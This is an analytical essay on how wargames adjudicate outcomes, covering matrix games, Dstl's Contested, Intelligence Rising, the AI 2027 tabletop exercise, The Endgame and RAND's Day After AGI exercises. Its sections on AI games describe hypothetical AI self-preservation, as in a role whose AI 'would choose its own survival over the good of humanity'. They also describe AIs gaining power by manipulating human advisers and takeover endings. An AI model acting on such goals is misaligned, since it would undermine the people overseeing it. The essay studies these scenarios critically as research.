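- The subject is so new that nobody knows what numbers to put into a model.
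- The aim is to find connections that existing models leave out.
- There isn't time to build a model.
- The game has to move between tactical details and national strategy.
- A "good enough" answer is the best anyone can get.

The REAIM game on military AI in the 2030s meets several of these conditions. No organisation has test data on how an Arctic liberation movement would respond to biosensors, and the students could see how a facilitator arrived at 60 per cent. The game doesn't meet the condition of having few players, which is probably one reason the designers split as many as 50 students among three boards.

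Sepinsky also argued that experts should debate the outcome of players' actions. He thinks the largest error in a wargame comes from people's inability to predict their own decisions. Even if the players are the officials who would handle the real crisis, they may choose differently when it happens, and a more accurate missile model won't correct that. A game can instead produce a plausible story. Sepinsky believes experts who argue and then compromise can weigh the likely outcomes better than dice alone can. Confidence in the story should rise with the number and knowledge of the experts, and readers should believe it as far as they trust the people who wrote it.

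He's probably right about the main source of error in policy games. But experts who agree on one outcome without rolling a die rule out the less likely ones, just as a vote does. If they compromise, they may settle on a partial success that none of them expected. So it seems better to have experts debate the odds and then roll a die to decide the outcome, as REAIM's facilitators do with the players' arguments.

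Sepinsky's assumption that experts will compromise is also open to question, given the quarrels over rulings that Pellegrino described at the same event. Sepinsky said that this style of adjudication works poorly when players' orders lack detail or don't fit together.

### Eloquence, rank and shared mistakes

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) often uses matrix games and values them for teaching and for exploring a new problem. Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) is more critical of their use in analysis. One complaint is that the games reward people who speak clearly and confidently in front of a group. A shy player with the better argument may get worse odds, or may not speak at all. Mouat warns that people who aren't fluent in the language of the game are also at a disadvantage, which matters at an international summit. In a REAIM fight, if a speech impresses the facilitator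 enough to raise the target from 6 to 7, the attacker's risk of destruction is halved.

Rank causes similar trouble. Dstl finds that the most senior or most expert person in the room can push out other views. Mouat has seen senior officers stop a game to prolong a discussion they found valuable. He has each side make its argument and then keep quiet, and when people vote by show of hands, he has the most senior person vote last. Secret cards offer better protection, because nobody can copy a senior officer's estimate. But if that officer has already argued for the action, everyone knows the officer's view before choosing a card.

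Members of a group can also all make the same mistake. Mouat supports group estimates with research on the wisdom of crowds, which requires people to have different information and judge independently, but players in a matrix game have just listened to the same arguments. Dstl warns that estimating odds as a group may simply reinforce groupthink. If nine officials have all read the same mistaken briefing on AI, they may all show 70 per cent, and their agreement will look like strong evidence even though it comes from a single source. Bringing in experts doesn't necessarily help with a new problem, since Mitchard and Ng cite research showing that experts generally fail to notice when their expertise no longer applies.

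Dstl has found that games drift towards the topics the players know best. Mouat adds that if all the counters on the map are military units, inexperienced players mostly argue for military actions. An analyst should therefore be careful about concluding that a risk is unimportant because nobody in the game mentioned it.

Matrix games are harder to manage with large groups. Mouat recommends six to eight roles and fewer than 20 people, and says the games lose some of their impact with more than 50. With eight roles and a half-hour turn, each action gets less than four minutes for the argument, the objections and the roll. REAIM's three boards let more people speak, but each of the two map boards still has up to 36 orders in a game. Even a four-hour session spent entirely on orders would leave less than seven minutes for each. The three boards' facilitators may also judge similar orders differently,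 so a scribe at each board tells the others what has happened, and four experts in Game Control have the final say.

Dstl's solution is a game called *Contested*, which it describes as "essentially a Matrix Game with rigid adjudication". Players choose from a long list of actions, and a booklet gives each action's chances of success and possible effects. Dstl had experts review these outcomes and tested them in play. A persuasive speech no longer changes the odds, and the same action gets the same odds in every run. But players can choose only actions the designers thought of, so the player who tried to get the British out of the Sudan by bringing down their government could have tried this only if a designer had anticipated it.

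## Intelligence Rising: an AI race game that moved from free play towards rules

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. Unlike *Contested*, it has written rules for only part of the game, research into AI. In politics, players may try anything, and the umpire, called the facilitator, decides what happens. The game began with almost no rules, and its designers added them over several years.

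### Free play, 2017 to 2019

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), joined two Oxford researchers in a role-play about the future of AI. According to CSER's own account of the game, *Intelligence Rising*, the role-play "did not end well". Avin developed the idea over the next two years with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. Their paper *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes more than 30 events, most of them free-form, with 3 to 70 participants.

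Players chose their own roles, from presidents and generals to academics and campaigners. The designers wanted realism without too much caution, so about one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought only 10 per cent likely in reality. A game lasted four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. The facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes with a random number generator, and announced them in a "world update".

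The results therefore depended heavily on what Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with American-style news reports of a general AI whose safety was disputed, a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars, and unemployment at 17.1 per cent. The unemployment figure rested on the facilitator's judgement, because the facilitator had determined both how technology progressed and what effects the players' actions had.

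After each game, the facilitator revealed any hidden facts, and players could record their disagreements with the rulings. This helped the designers check their biases, but it came too late to change the game. The designers also struggled to identify patterns because each group played different roles in a different scenario.

### The tabletop version

In September 2019 a larger group turned the role-play into a tabletop game during a five-day workshop in Oxford. According to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), the new version fixed the number of teams at four, two for governments and two for technology companies. In the first design these were the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent.

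A "technology tree" set out which advances in AI a team had to make before it could attempt others. Each team had a limited supply of "talent" (researchers) to divide among projects. It could also take only two open-ended policy actions per turn, so players had to set priorities. The facilitator tracked each team's budget, soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power.

The designers hoped that a more constrained game would make patterns easier to see. They also had specific questions, such as when a company keeps research secret and how US-China relations affect what gets built. CSER also reports that the codified game was more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully, and required less expertise from facilitators.

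Restricting the game to four powerful teams removed most of the roles people had played before. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend this by noting that, in the free-form games, teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it had little effect on events. But a facilitator decided how much a campaign group could achieve in those games, so the observation may partly reflect the facilitator's view of who matters.

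### Victory, defeat and the online version

The team held a second workshop in February 2020 and then had to move the game online because of the pandemic. It simplified the technology tree to two lanes, one for language and models of the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, player teams can build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that pursues its own goals, or a broad collection of AI services.

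The new version also had formal conditions for winning and losing, listed in the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. A team wins if it safely develops transformative AI, or if its budget or one of its three powers stays 3 points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to 0 or if anyone develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. The designers also wrote "concerns", harmful effects of AI products that players could try to reduce. According to CSER, a core aim of these later changes was to keep the game focused on its objectives and make it easier to evaluate.

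### One turn

Suppose a game reaches its third turn. Each turn represents two years, and the teams have about half an hour to negotiate and decide. Each team commits to two policy actions and a research plan before learning what the others have chosen. At least one action must be public, but the team can keep the other action and its research secret.

Alphabet puts three of its five units of talent on the next level of language AI and the other two on safety research. China publicly proposes a treaty on AI safety and secretly orders a cyber operation to steal Alphabet's results. The US government offers more visas to AI researchers and tries to nationalise Alphabet's AI laboratory.

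The facilitator resolves everything at once, starting in this example with research. In the 2019 version, a project got one die for each unit of talent. The slides for the later version specify six-sided dice, with a 5 or 6 as a success. The published rules don't give the number of successes a project needs, which makes a large difference to its chances:

| Dice rolled | At least one success | At least two successes |
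|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% |

If the later version kept the rule of one die per unit of talent, Alphabet rolls three dice for its language project. It could roll five by moving its other two units from safety to the project. That would raise its chance of completing the project by about a quarter if the project needs one success, and more than double it if the project needs two. A company's temptation to neglect safety therefore depends partly on how many successes the designers chose to require.

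Success also brings rewards. In the slides' examples, a research paper on a general language model gives the team another unit of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds to its budget, and automated propaganda adds to its soft power. More talent means more dice in the next turn, so an early lead tends to grow. The designers modelled this on what they had seen at the AI company DeepMind in 2019, where a concentration of good researchers attracted more.

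China's cyber operation has no public formula. The facilitator considers the teams' powers and rolls "multiple" dice, but the slides don't give the number. If one success is enough, the theft has a 56 per cent chance of working if the facilitator allows two dice and 80 per cent with four.

Nationalising the laboratory requires even more judgement. Facilitators made American teams pass extra checks, for example to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. If each check means rolling three dice and getting at least one success, a government has a 70 per cent chance of passing one check but only about a 50 per cent chance of passing two.

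The facilitator then narrates the public results and tells teams privately about the secret ones. If Alphabet's new product has raised concerns that nobody deals with, global stability falls before the next turn.

### Is the AI safe?

When a team reaches transformative AI, the facilitator judges how safe the system is likely to be, and the team usually rolls dice to determine whether it is safe. Several teams often reach this point in the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to make the ending bad.

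This makes the facilitator's judgement very important. If two teams deploy and the facilitator gives each system a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 49 per cent. A facilitator who gave the same systems a 50 per cent chance each would lower it to 25 per cent. Even after a successful international agreement to slow down, the facilitator typically asked for a roll to represent the remaining difficulty of governing the technology and making it safe.

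Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed on how to resolve nationalisation and how to decide whether an advanced system is safe. They call these differences small but don't measure them, and either ruling can determine how a game ends. The three main facilitators have doctorates in computer science, management information systems, and the history and philosophy of science. None of these is in international relations, although many games end in a confrontation between great powers.

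Online play made it harder for facilitators to keep track of the whole game world, because they had to follow parallel video calls and private messages. The authors noticed that players were also more distracted and less creative online, but don't think these differences directly affected the stories that emerged.

### The study of 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most groups had 8 to 12 people and came from organizations such as AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities. In at least 39 games, some players worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so.

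The study draws on the recollections of three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. The team had asked facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes by how strongly they had featured, but facilitators did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest they relied on memory, helped in some cases by a report they had written for the client.

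The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, hadn't facilitated any of the games. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games and had all three list their answers to the study's questions independently, so that they couldn't copy each other. They then met to sort the answers into groups. But the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, partly to adjust the game, and the paper acknowledges that their reflections aren't independent. A pattern that all three remember is therefore weaker evidence than the same pattern reported by three strangers.

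They also give few counts. A pattern appears "often", in "most games" or in "quite a few", so a reader usually can't tell whether it appeared in 10 games or 30.

### What kept happening

The facilitators remembered companies racing to advance AI, and governments joining in by backing their own companies. Teams stole research through cyber operations, particularly late in the game. When one side approached transformative AI, the side in second place sometimes attacked it. Governments reacted to problems caused by the previous generation of AI and seldom prepared for the next. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, but somebody usually broke it.

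The paper lists the relevant game rules next to most of these patterns, which makes it easier to ask how much of each pattern came from the players rather than the rules.

Much of the governments' slowness came from the game's design. The designers say they built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Global stability typically started at 7 out of 10 and dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, partly because of concerns they had written into the technology tree. But players also failed to adapt. They went through the same cycle several times in a game, and some players on government teams still focused on disinformation or data governance while companies were pursuing transformative AI.

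Players also competed hard for AI talent, unsurprisingly, because the game converts talent into dice. The rules also make cyber theft attractive by giving each team a cyber score, allowing secret actions and letting a team win with a large enough lead in cyber power. The frequency of theft in the game therefore gives little extra reason to worry about the theft of AI systems, though experts may well have other good reasons.

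The contrast between American and Chinese nationalisation came largely from the facilitators' rulings. According to the paper, complete nationalisation was acceptable in China but not in the West, which often helped China. For example, the American team faced extra checks. Players responded sensibly to the resulting odds, but those odds reflected the facilitators' own view of the two political systems.

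The racing itself is harder to attribute to the rules. The victory conditions clearly encourage it, since a team can win by being first to build safe transformative AI, but Avin and colleagues had already seen it in the 2019 game, before the designers formalised those conditions. In almost all those games, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced AI, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous. The formal victory conditions therefore can't have been the only cause. The technology tree may also have encouraged players by always showing a next step.

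Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games made them much more concerned about a war over AI. They argue that a state may see a rival's transformative AI as a threat to its existence, especially if no treaty protects its independence afterwards. This is plausible, but attacks by the side in second place are limited evidence for it, because the game stops soon after somebody deploys such a system. A player has little reason to hold back in the final turn, whereas a real government would face the consequences of starting a war.

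### Broken agreements and elections

After an agreement to slow down, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to defect. The better the teams' inspections were designed, the harder it was to defect. Usually at least one team defected, but this can happen even when each party is likely to comply. If each of four parties has a 20 per cent chance of defecting, at least one will do so 59 per cent of the time. Being asked may also have given the idea to players who hadn't been considering it.

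The rules required an American election every two turns. The facilitator rolled dice to decide the winner, taking account of events such as unrest or foreign interference, and the players decided what the new president did. The paper reports that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements and often led to a bad ending.

Those decisions may not be a good guide to real presidents. The paper notes that even American players weren't good at switching from a president of one party to one of the other. It interprets the variety of portrayals as a sign that the real outcome is uncertain, but the variety could also mean that the players didn't know how to play the part. Gruetzemacher has since treated the pattern as confirmed. In March 2025, after a change of government in Washington, he told Axios that the race was very sensitive to such changes and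 "that's exactly what we're seeing right now" (Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*).

### Findings that belong mainly to the players

In all the games the three facilitators observed, no team delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. This is probably the study's most interesting finding, since the rules permitted a delay and facilitators explicitly offered deploying teams that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about the risks before they arrived, and some had spent earlier turns arguing for safety.

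The rules still influenced the choice, because a team that waited could lose to a rival and the game was nearly over by then. The result shows that people who worry about AI safety can be drawn into taking the gamble, but it doesn't show how often real executives would take it. Players sometimes paused before anyone had reached transformative AI, and those games often went better. The facilitators' narration and the safety rolls produced those better endings, so they can't confirm that a real pause would work.

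The players representing the Chinese government and its technology company also tended to act as a single team. They sat together and planned joint actions, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and hadn't told them to cooperate. Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and the companies as generally less responsible than either government. Most players came from Europe and North America, so their portrayal of China reflects how educated Westerners imagine it more than how it would act.

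### The authors' defence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They warn that facilitators who also designed the game push its stories in particular directions, both deliberately and unintentionally. They argue that Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and that an open choice of actions still makes it useful for exploring possible futures. Players with expert knowledge also make the actions more realistic.

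That defence works well when the game is used to generate ideas. If a player thinks of a way around a treaty that no one else in the room had considered, the idea is valuable whatever the result of the dice roll. The defence works less well for the paper's recommendations, which include preparing legal options for nationalising AI companies. Recommendations to governments need more support than the fact that something happened repeatedly in a game with these rules.

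The paper also argues that the game's technology tree, which dates from 2020, was a surprisingly reasonable model of AI progress up to 2024. Its designers had deliberately made progress faster than they expected, to show players that it might surprise them and to keep the political setting familiar. Actual progress was then closer to the game than to their own forecasts. This is evidence in favour of the tree, but not of the facilitators' judgements about treaties, elections or war. The paper concedes that the game missed the importance of start-ups, which appeared only as outside shocks while large companies had the leading roles.

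They would like other teams to create and run their own AI games so that people can compare the lessons. This is the right way to test whether another team would reach the same finding. The evidence would be much stronger if companies also raced in a game with different designers, no technology tree and no prize for being first.

### Evaluation and redesign

The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay now runs the game. In its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), the trustees reported that they had collected surveys and interviews but hadn't yet formally published the findings of their evaluations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described a separate study of the players as still under way in 2025. Such a study could show whether the game changes people's knowledge and attitudes, but not whether the patterns are true of the world, because a game can teach a mistaken lesson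 very effectively.

The charity has also standardised its materials to make workshops more consistent. By 2024 it had at least eight facilitators, four of them still in training. With that many, it could measure how much their rulings differ by asking each of them to rule separately on the same logged attempts at nationalisation, much as Epstein had AI umpires rule repeatedly on the same actions.

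By March 2025, Axios reported, teams could represent newer companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a full game took four to five hours. The Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay* entry shows that the charity spent about £220,000 in the year to April 2025 and that the game was still its main activity. Only some versions of the game have moved towards rules. The five that CSER lists include free-form ones for large groups and for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. Other AI games, such as the AI Futures Project's exercise and The Endgame, leave almost everything to a game master.

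In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern the most advanced AI. It was the largest change to the rules since the online version. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with the policy tree out of their study. Comparing those games with the 43 in the study would help explain why governments in the game were so slow to regulate. If teams with the policy tree regulate earlier, the players in the 43 games may have lacked ideas. If they don't, the pace of the technology tree or the players' priorities are more likely causes.

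## The AI Futures Project exercise and The Endgame: outcomes decided by a game master

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, runs a tabletop exercise based on its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes AI systems that speed up AI research until they become superhuman by the end of 2027, and it has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Players start partway through the story and create their own ending, while a facilitator decides the results of most of their actions.

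### A dozen roles and a forecast

The exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, and the group has run it more than 30 times. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The standard game starts in April 2027, when a US company has just built a superhuman programmer and China is running a stolen copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last point in its scenario that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

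In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, an AI researcher, describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. Other roles included the US president, the president's chief of staff, and one person who stood in for everybody working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which AI improved at the pace of the forecast. Adler began by rolling dice to determine his character's values, and the result was an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity.

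The facilitator handles most of the rest. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance of a version that starts in January 2028, calls this person "Reality". Reality plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

Suppose in the second round the president orders the company to stop training its next model. The chief executive agrees in public but secretly continues with half the computers, and the president asks the intelligence agencies to check whether the company has stopped. If nobody plays the agencies, the facilitator decides whether they discover the training. The facilitator must also decide how much using only half the computers delays the next model, because the forecast describes an uninterrupted race.

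| Part of the game | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Opening situation | The organisers write it in advance |
| Pace of AI progress | The forecast, until players disrupt it |
| The AI's starting values | Dice, from a range the organisers chose |
| What each role tries to do | The player |
| Whether a contested action works | The facilitator, sometimes with dice |
| How the rest of the world reacts | The facilitator |

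The exercise is mostly free adjudication with a scripted opening. Little is public about how facilitators make decisions. When the AI Futures Project asked for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, one interested reader replied that its summary of the exercise contained "precious little mechanical information". The group wants language models to play the other characters online, so that nobody has to facilitate.

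The roll for the AI's values also depends on a judgement the organisers make before play. If four faces of a six-sided die stand for a misaligned AI, about 20 of 30 games will have one, and if two faces do, about 10 will. The share of games with a misaligned AI therefore reflects the organisers' opinion of how hard alignment is. How players respond to such an AI is more informative, although Adler points out that a real superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would make better plans than he could.

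### What thirty games can show

The AI Futures Project reports that most games end with somebody building superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some games but not in others. In some games governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war.

With thirty games from much the same starting point, an analyst could, for example, count how often the US government took over the leading company and check whether it did so more often after a cyberattack. That would require a record of the orders and rulings in each game, but the group's public summary describes frequency only in words such as "sometimes" and "a few". The games may well have improved the organisers' thinking, as they say, but an outsider can't check the lessons they drew.

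The exercise can't independently confirm the forecast in *AI 2027* either. More than a dozen early games, with hundreds of players, informed the scenario, and the exercise now takes its pace of AI progress from it. If a game unfolds much like the scenario, that is partly because the same people designed both.

### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

The group also varies the starting assumptions. One participant described playing two such variants. In the first, the US government was more competent and more worried about an AI takeover than the organisers expect it to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans achieved their pause and won easily. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar plan, in which action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

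In the second variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other players had their governments and companies act as they expected those institutions to behave. China failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States leads in computing power, so if talks fail it can expect to win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China expects to lose the race, so it will accept almost any deal that guarantees it a share of the benefits. In the first game, China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support a counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes the pause, it has little to offer a US government that doesn't fear a takeover.

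This is a sensible argument, but the two results add little support to it. Even if the variants made no difference and the humans had the same chance of winning each game, p, the chance that they would win the first and lose the second is p × (1 − p), which can be as high as one in four (when p is one half). Still assuming no difference, the chance of getting the same split every time if the group played each variant five times would be at most 1 in 1,024. The range of endings in the standard game also suggests how much outcomes can vary without any change in the scenario.

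Some of the players also changed between the two games, and some may have negotiated better than others. In "Optimal China", the AI player drew goals that made the AI seek power within certain ethical limits. A milder AI might have left the humans in charge even without a pause. If nobody played Brazil in the first game, the facilitator decided that Brazil was afraid of Washington, and another facilitator might have let it support China's counterproposal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought that China could have played more aggressively and wanted to try the variant again. He also pointed out that the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act.

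Repeating both games would not show whether a cautious China helps at all, because the American government also changes, from cautious in the first game to not cautious in the second. To find that out, the group would need to compare "Optimal China" with games in which neither government is especially cautious.

The AIs' victory also depended on how persuasive they were. They gained influence by advising the humans, who couldn't compete without AI advisers, and they used every conflict between people to advance their own goals. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. With less persuasive AIs, the humans in "Optimal China" might have lost more slowly, or not at all.

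### The Endgame

The Endgame, by D. Scott Phoenix, puts about 40 players into a similar situation for three rounds. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer who attended a preview in Berkeley, describes the game. A megagame is a game for dozens of players in several teams. Teams of about three played AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the US and Chinese governments, investors, the public and the AI itself. Phoenix had removed the European Union after its players found little to do.

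Players could declare almost any action. OpenAI's team could release a new model simply by announcing it, and China's team could launch a cyberattack the same way. The game did not limit players' money, chips or staff. The only limits were the players' imagination, what suited their roles, and the discretion of the game master, who decided the outcomes.

The designer's main criticism is that players couldn't tell what the game master would allow. A team that wanted to build chip factories in the Texas desert, for example, wouldn't know whether it could, whether it could do something else in the same round, or what would happen if another team interfered. Players have to guess, so a bold player may achieve more than a cautious one with the same role. It is also hard to learn from the moves that nobody made, because a team may have rejected an idea or simply assumed that it was against the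 rules.

Unlimited actions also hide teams' priorities. Teams never had to choose between building factories and lobbying Congress, for example, whereas the limits on talent and policy actions in Intelligence Rising would have forced such a choice.

At least one important action never got a ruling. The three players on the public's team spent two rounds complaining and then launched what looked like a coup against the US government, but the game ended without settling whether it succeeded. Some players were also unsure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence with its own aims or people misusing powerful models, two threats that call for different responses. An umpire can prevent this kind of confusion with a sentence at the start, even in a game with no other rules.

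The designer would add five resources to a second version: chip factories, infrastructure, computing power, talent and money. Companies would need them to train models, and each new model would earn money but might be dangerous. The AI team would start with almost no abilities, gain more as the models improved, and keep its real strength secret. Somebody would have to choose all the numbers, including the chance that a new model is dangerous, but players could at least see some of them before making their decisions.

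These additions would take time to explain, and Phoenix needed AI executives at a conference to learn the game very quickly. The designer doesn't blame him for keeping it simple.

### Two minutes for a ruling

Someone who had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures game thought the two were about equally educational, although The Endgame took an hour and a half and the AI Futures game took more than six hours. The player complained that in both games, the game master had time only for quick, improvised rulings on players' creative strategies, which made it hard to trust that those strategies would really have led to the results.

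The schedules explain much of this. Three rounds in 90 minutes allow half an hour per round. Forty people in teams of three make about 13 teams, so the game master can give each team at most a little over two minutes per round, and less if the players use some of that time to talk to each other. In a 30-minute AI Futures round, a dozen roles get two and a half minutes each. The longer game has more rounds but hardly any more time for each ruling. One local group that borrowed the exercise planned ten-minute turns for up to 20 people, which leaves as little as 30 seconds each.

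Quick rulings harm unusual plans the most. A facilitator who has run the exercise many times has probably thought about what happens when China hacks an American company, and can answer in seconds. A plan nobody has tried before needs more thought but gets the same two minutes. In a busy game, such plans may get the least reliable rulings, even though free adjudication is supposed to be best at handling them.

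### Moves that no rule foresaw

The speed and openness of free rulings also have advantages. In the "Optimal China" game, the AI's goals included following its developer's written instructions for how its models should behave. The players used OpenAI's real instructions, which they interpreted as putting human rights and similar principles ahead of obeying the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives from whoever is running it). When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. A written rule could cover this situation only if the designer had thought of it beforehand.

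In the same game, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, and Taiwan, which makes most of the new chips, became much more important. Suppose the world's computers represent 20 months of chip production, so another month adds 5 per cent. If missiles destroy three-quarters of them, the rest represent 5 months of production, and another month adds 20 per cent. This reasoning holds whether or not the facilitator was right to rule that the strikes succeeded.

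Organisers can also move a free game to a new subject without building new tables. Sentient Futures, which works on the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, first ran the AI Futures exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. It then wrote a scenario about animals, tried it at one event, revised it, and ran it again in Warsaw in September 2025. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media in four rounds over three hours.

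The Warsaw game began in January 2029, with China exporting to parts of Africa an AI system for raising caged chickens. In the first round, the American team banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. The EU blocked the Chinese chicken, so China offered a cage-free version. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until American companies developed AGI, which could replace the strikers. The government then ordered the company to fire them. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the US president.

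A standard AI race game would have had no rule for most of these moves, and several of them are worth campaigners' attention. For example, the players' reasoning implies that if a strike by AI workers is effective only while the company needs them, its organisers should try to win lasting commitments early. This would be useful even if AGI arrived much later than in the game.

Sentient Futures also drew broader lessons, some of which depend heavily on rulings. It reports that large campaigns in Africa against the Chinese system barely affected consumers, who cared more about price and availability. The roles it lists don't include consumers, so this was probably the facilitator's view of how people would shop. Its conclusion that ordinary campaigning had too little time to work depends on how many months each round represented and how soon AGI arrived, which in Warsaw was after the second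 of four rounds.

Every run also ended with the United States and China heading towards war and animal welfare pushed aside. One participant found it striking that both games with the animal scenario ended this way. But the runs shared an organiser and a format built around an AI race between the two countries. Sentient Futures says that in a future game it might make players direct more of their actions at animals and fewer at the race. If that changed the ending, the sidelining of animals would have come partly from the format. Other groups could make the same change, because Sentient Futures has published its materials for them to run the game.

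## RAND's Day After AGI exercises: a written scenario in place of rulings

Game masters in the large AI games often have only a minute or two to rule on a plan. RAND, which built the two Cold War Games of the 1950s, avoids this problem in its Day After AGI exercises by not ruling on plans. Its researchers write the whole crisis beforehand, in two scripted turns, and ask officials and experts what they would advise the US president to do. Rich Girven of RAND reported in late 2025 that the team had run 52 exercises over the previous year, using nine scenarios. According to RAND's web page for the series, *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total is now in the hundreds.

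### Two turns in two hours

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the format. An exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who don't need to prepare. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of department heads who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. Participants represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate anyone who has held the job. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the scenario doesn't mention is assumed to be unchanged.

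In turn one, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, which of its fictional staff's options it should choose, and what might follow. In turn two, the expert returns with news, usually bad, and the group discusses the crisis again. At the end, the facilitator asks participants what they now think of their first response. Some exercises finish with "backcasting", in which participants consider what somebody could have done earlier to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

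Smith and colleagues describe no way for a decision in turn one to alter turn two. Participants look back on their earlier advice, but nobody works out what that advice would have led to. This is less jarring than it sounds because the committee only makes recommendations, which the president may have ignored. The fictional president did so in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues when he used an AI weapon that some teams had advised against.

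The expert still makes some rulings. If a participant asks whether the government can switch off every delivery robot in California, the expert's answer determines what the group can do, and another expert might answer differently. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its list of options between runs to sharpen the discussion. The four groups therefore faced similar but not identical situations.

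### A method from 1993

RAND developed the Day After method for the US Air Force after the Cold War, to study how the United States might respond if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four scenarios and 239 participants from the armed forces, government departments, Congress, think tanks and the press. Groups of 6 to 12 advised a president in three steps, writing him a memo after each. They began on "The Day Of" a critical change, such as a new nuclear power threatening to use its weapons. They then moved to "The Day After" somebody had used nuclear weapons. Finally they went back to "The Day Before", months or years earlier, to look for policies that would make the crisis less likely or less harmful.

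*Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a post on a gaming blog, says the last step sets the method apart from other crisis exercises. The post compares this step to a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine their plan has already failed and write down why. The AGI exercises reduce the step to the optional backcasting at the end.

Millot and colleagues also considered a game with one group playing the United States and another playing the new nuclear power. This would have tested participants' views, but the researchers rejected it because the games might differ too much to compare the strategies, and running them would have distracted the researchers from watching the participants.

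The RAND researchers rejected a questionnaire partly because the answers would depend too much on how the questions were worded. But their own method has a similar weakness, since a scenario is in effect a very long question. They did not claim that their results were statistically relevant, though they believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington.

In 1995 RAND used the method to study cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a scenario in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia in about 2000, and cyberattacks hit both Saudi Arabia and the United States. More than 170 people took part over several months, while the designers kept revising the scenario. Most groups appeared to take the threat more seriously as the exercise went on.

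Participants' opinions may have shifted in 1995 because they learned about a subject that was new to many of them. But the designers had packed the more severe possible attacks into a short period, and no group could discover during play that any of these attacks would have failed. Levine had worried in 1964 that playing out a scenario would make it seem more likely than it was. The shift shows why a scripted exercise is poor evidence of how serious a threat is, though it doesn't prove Levine right.

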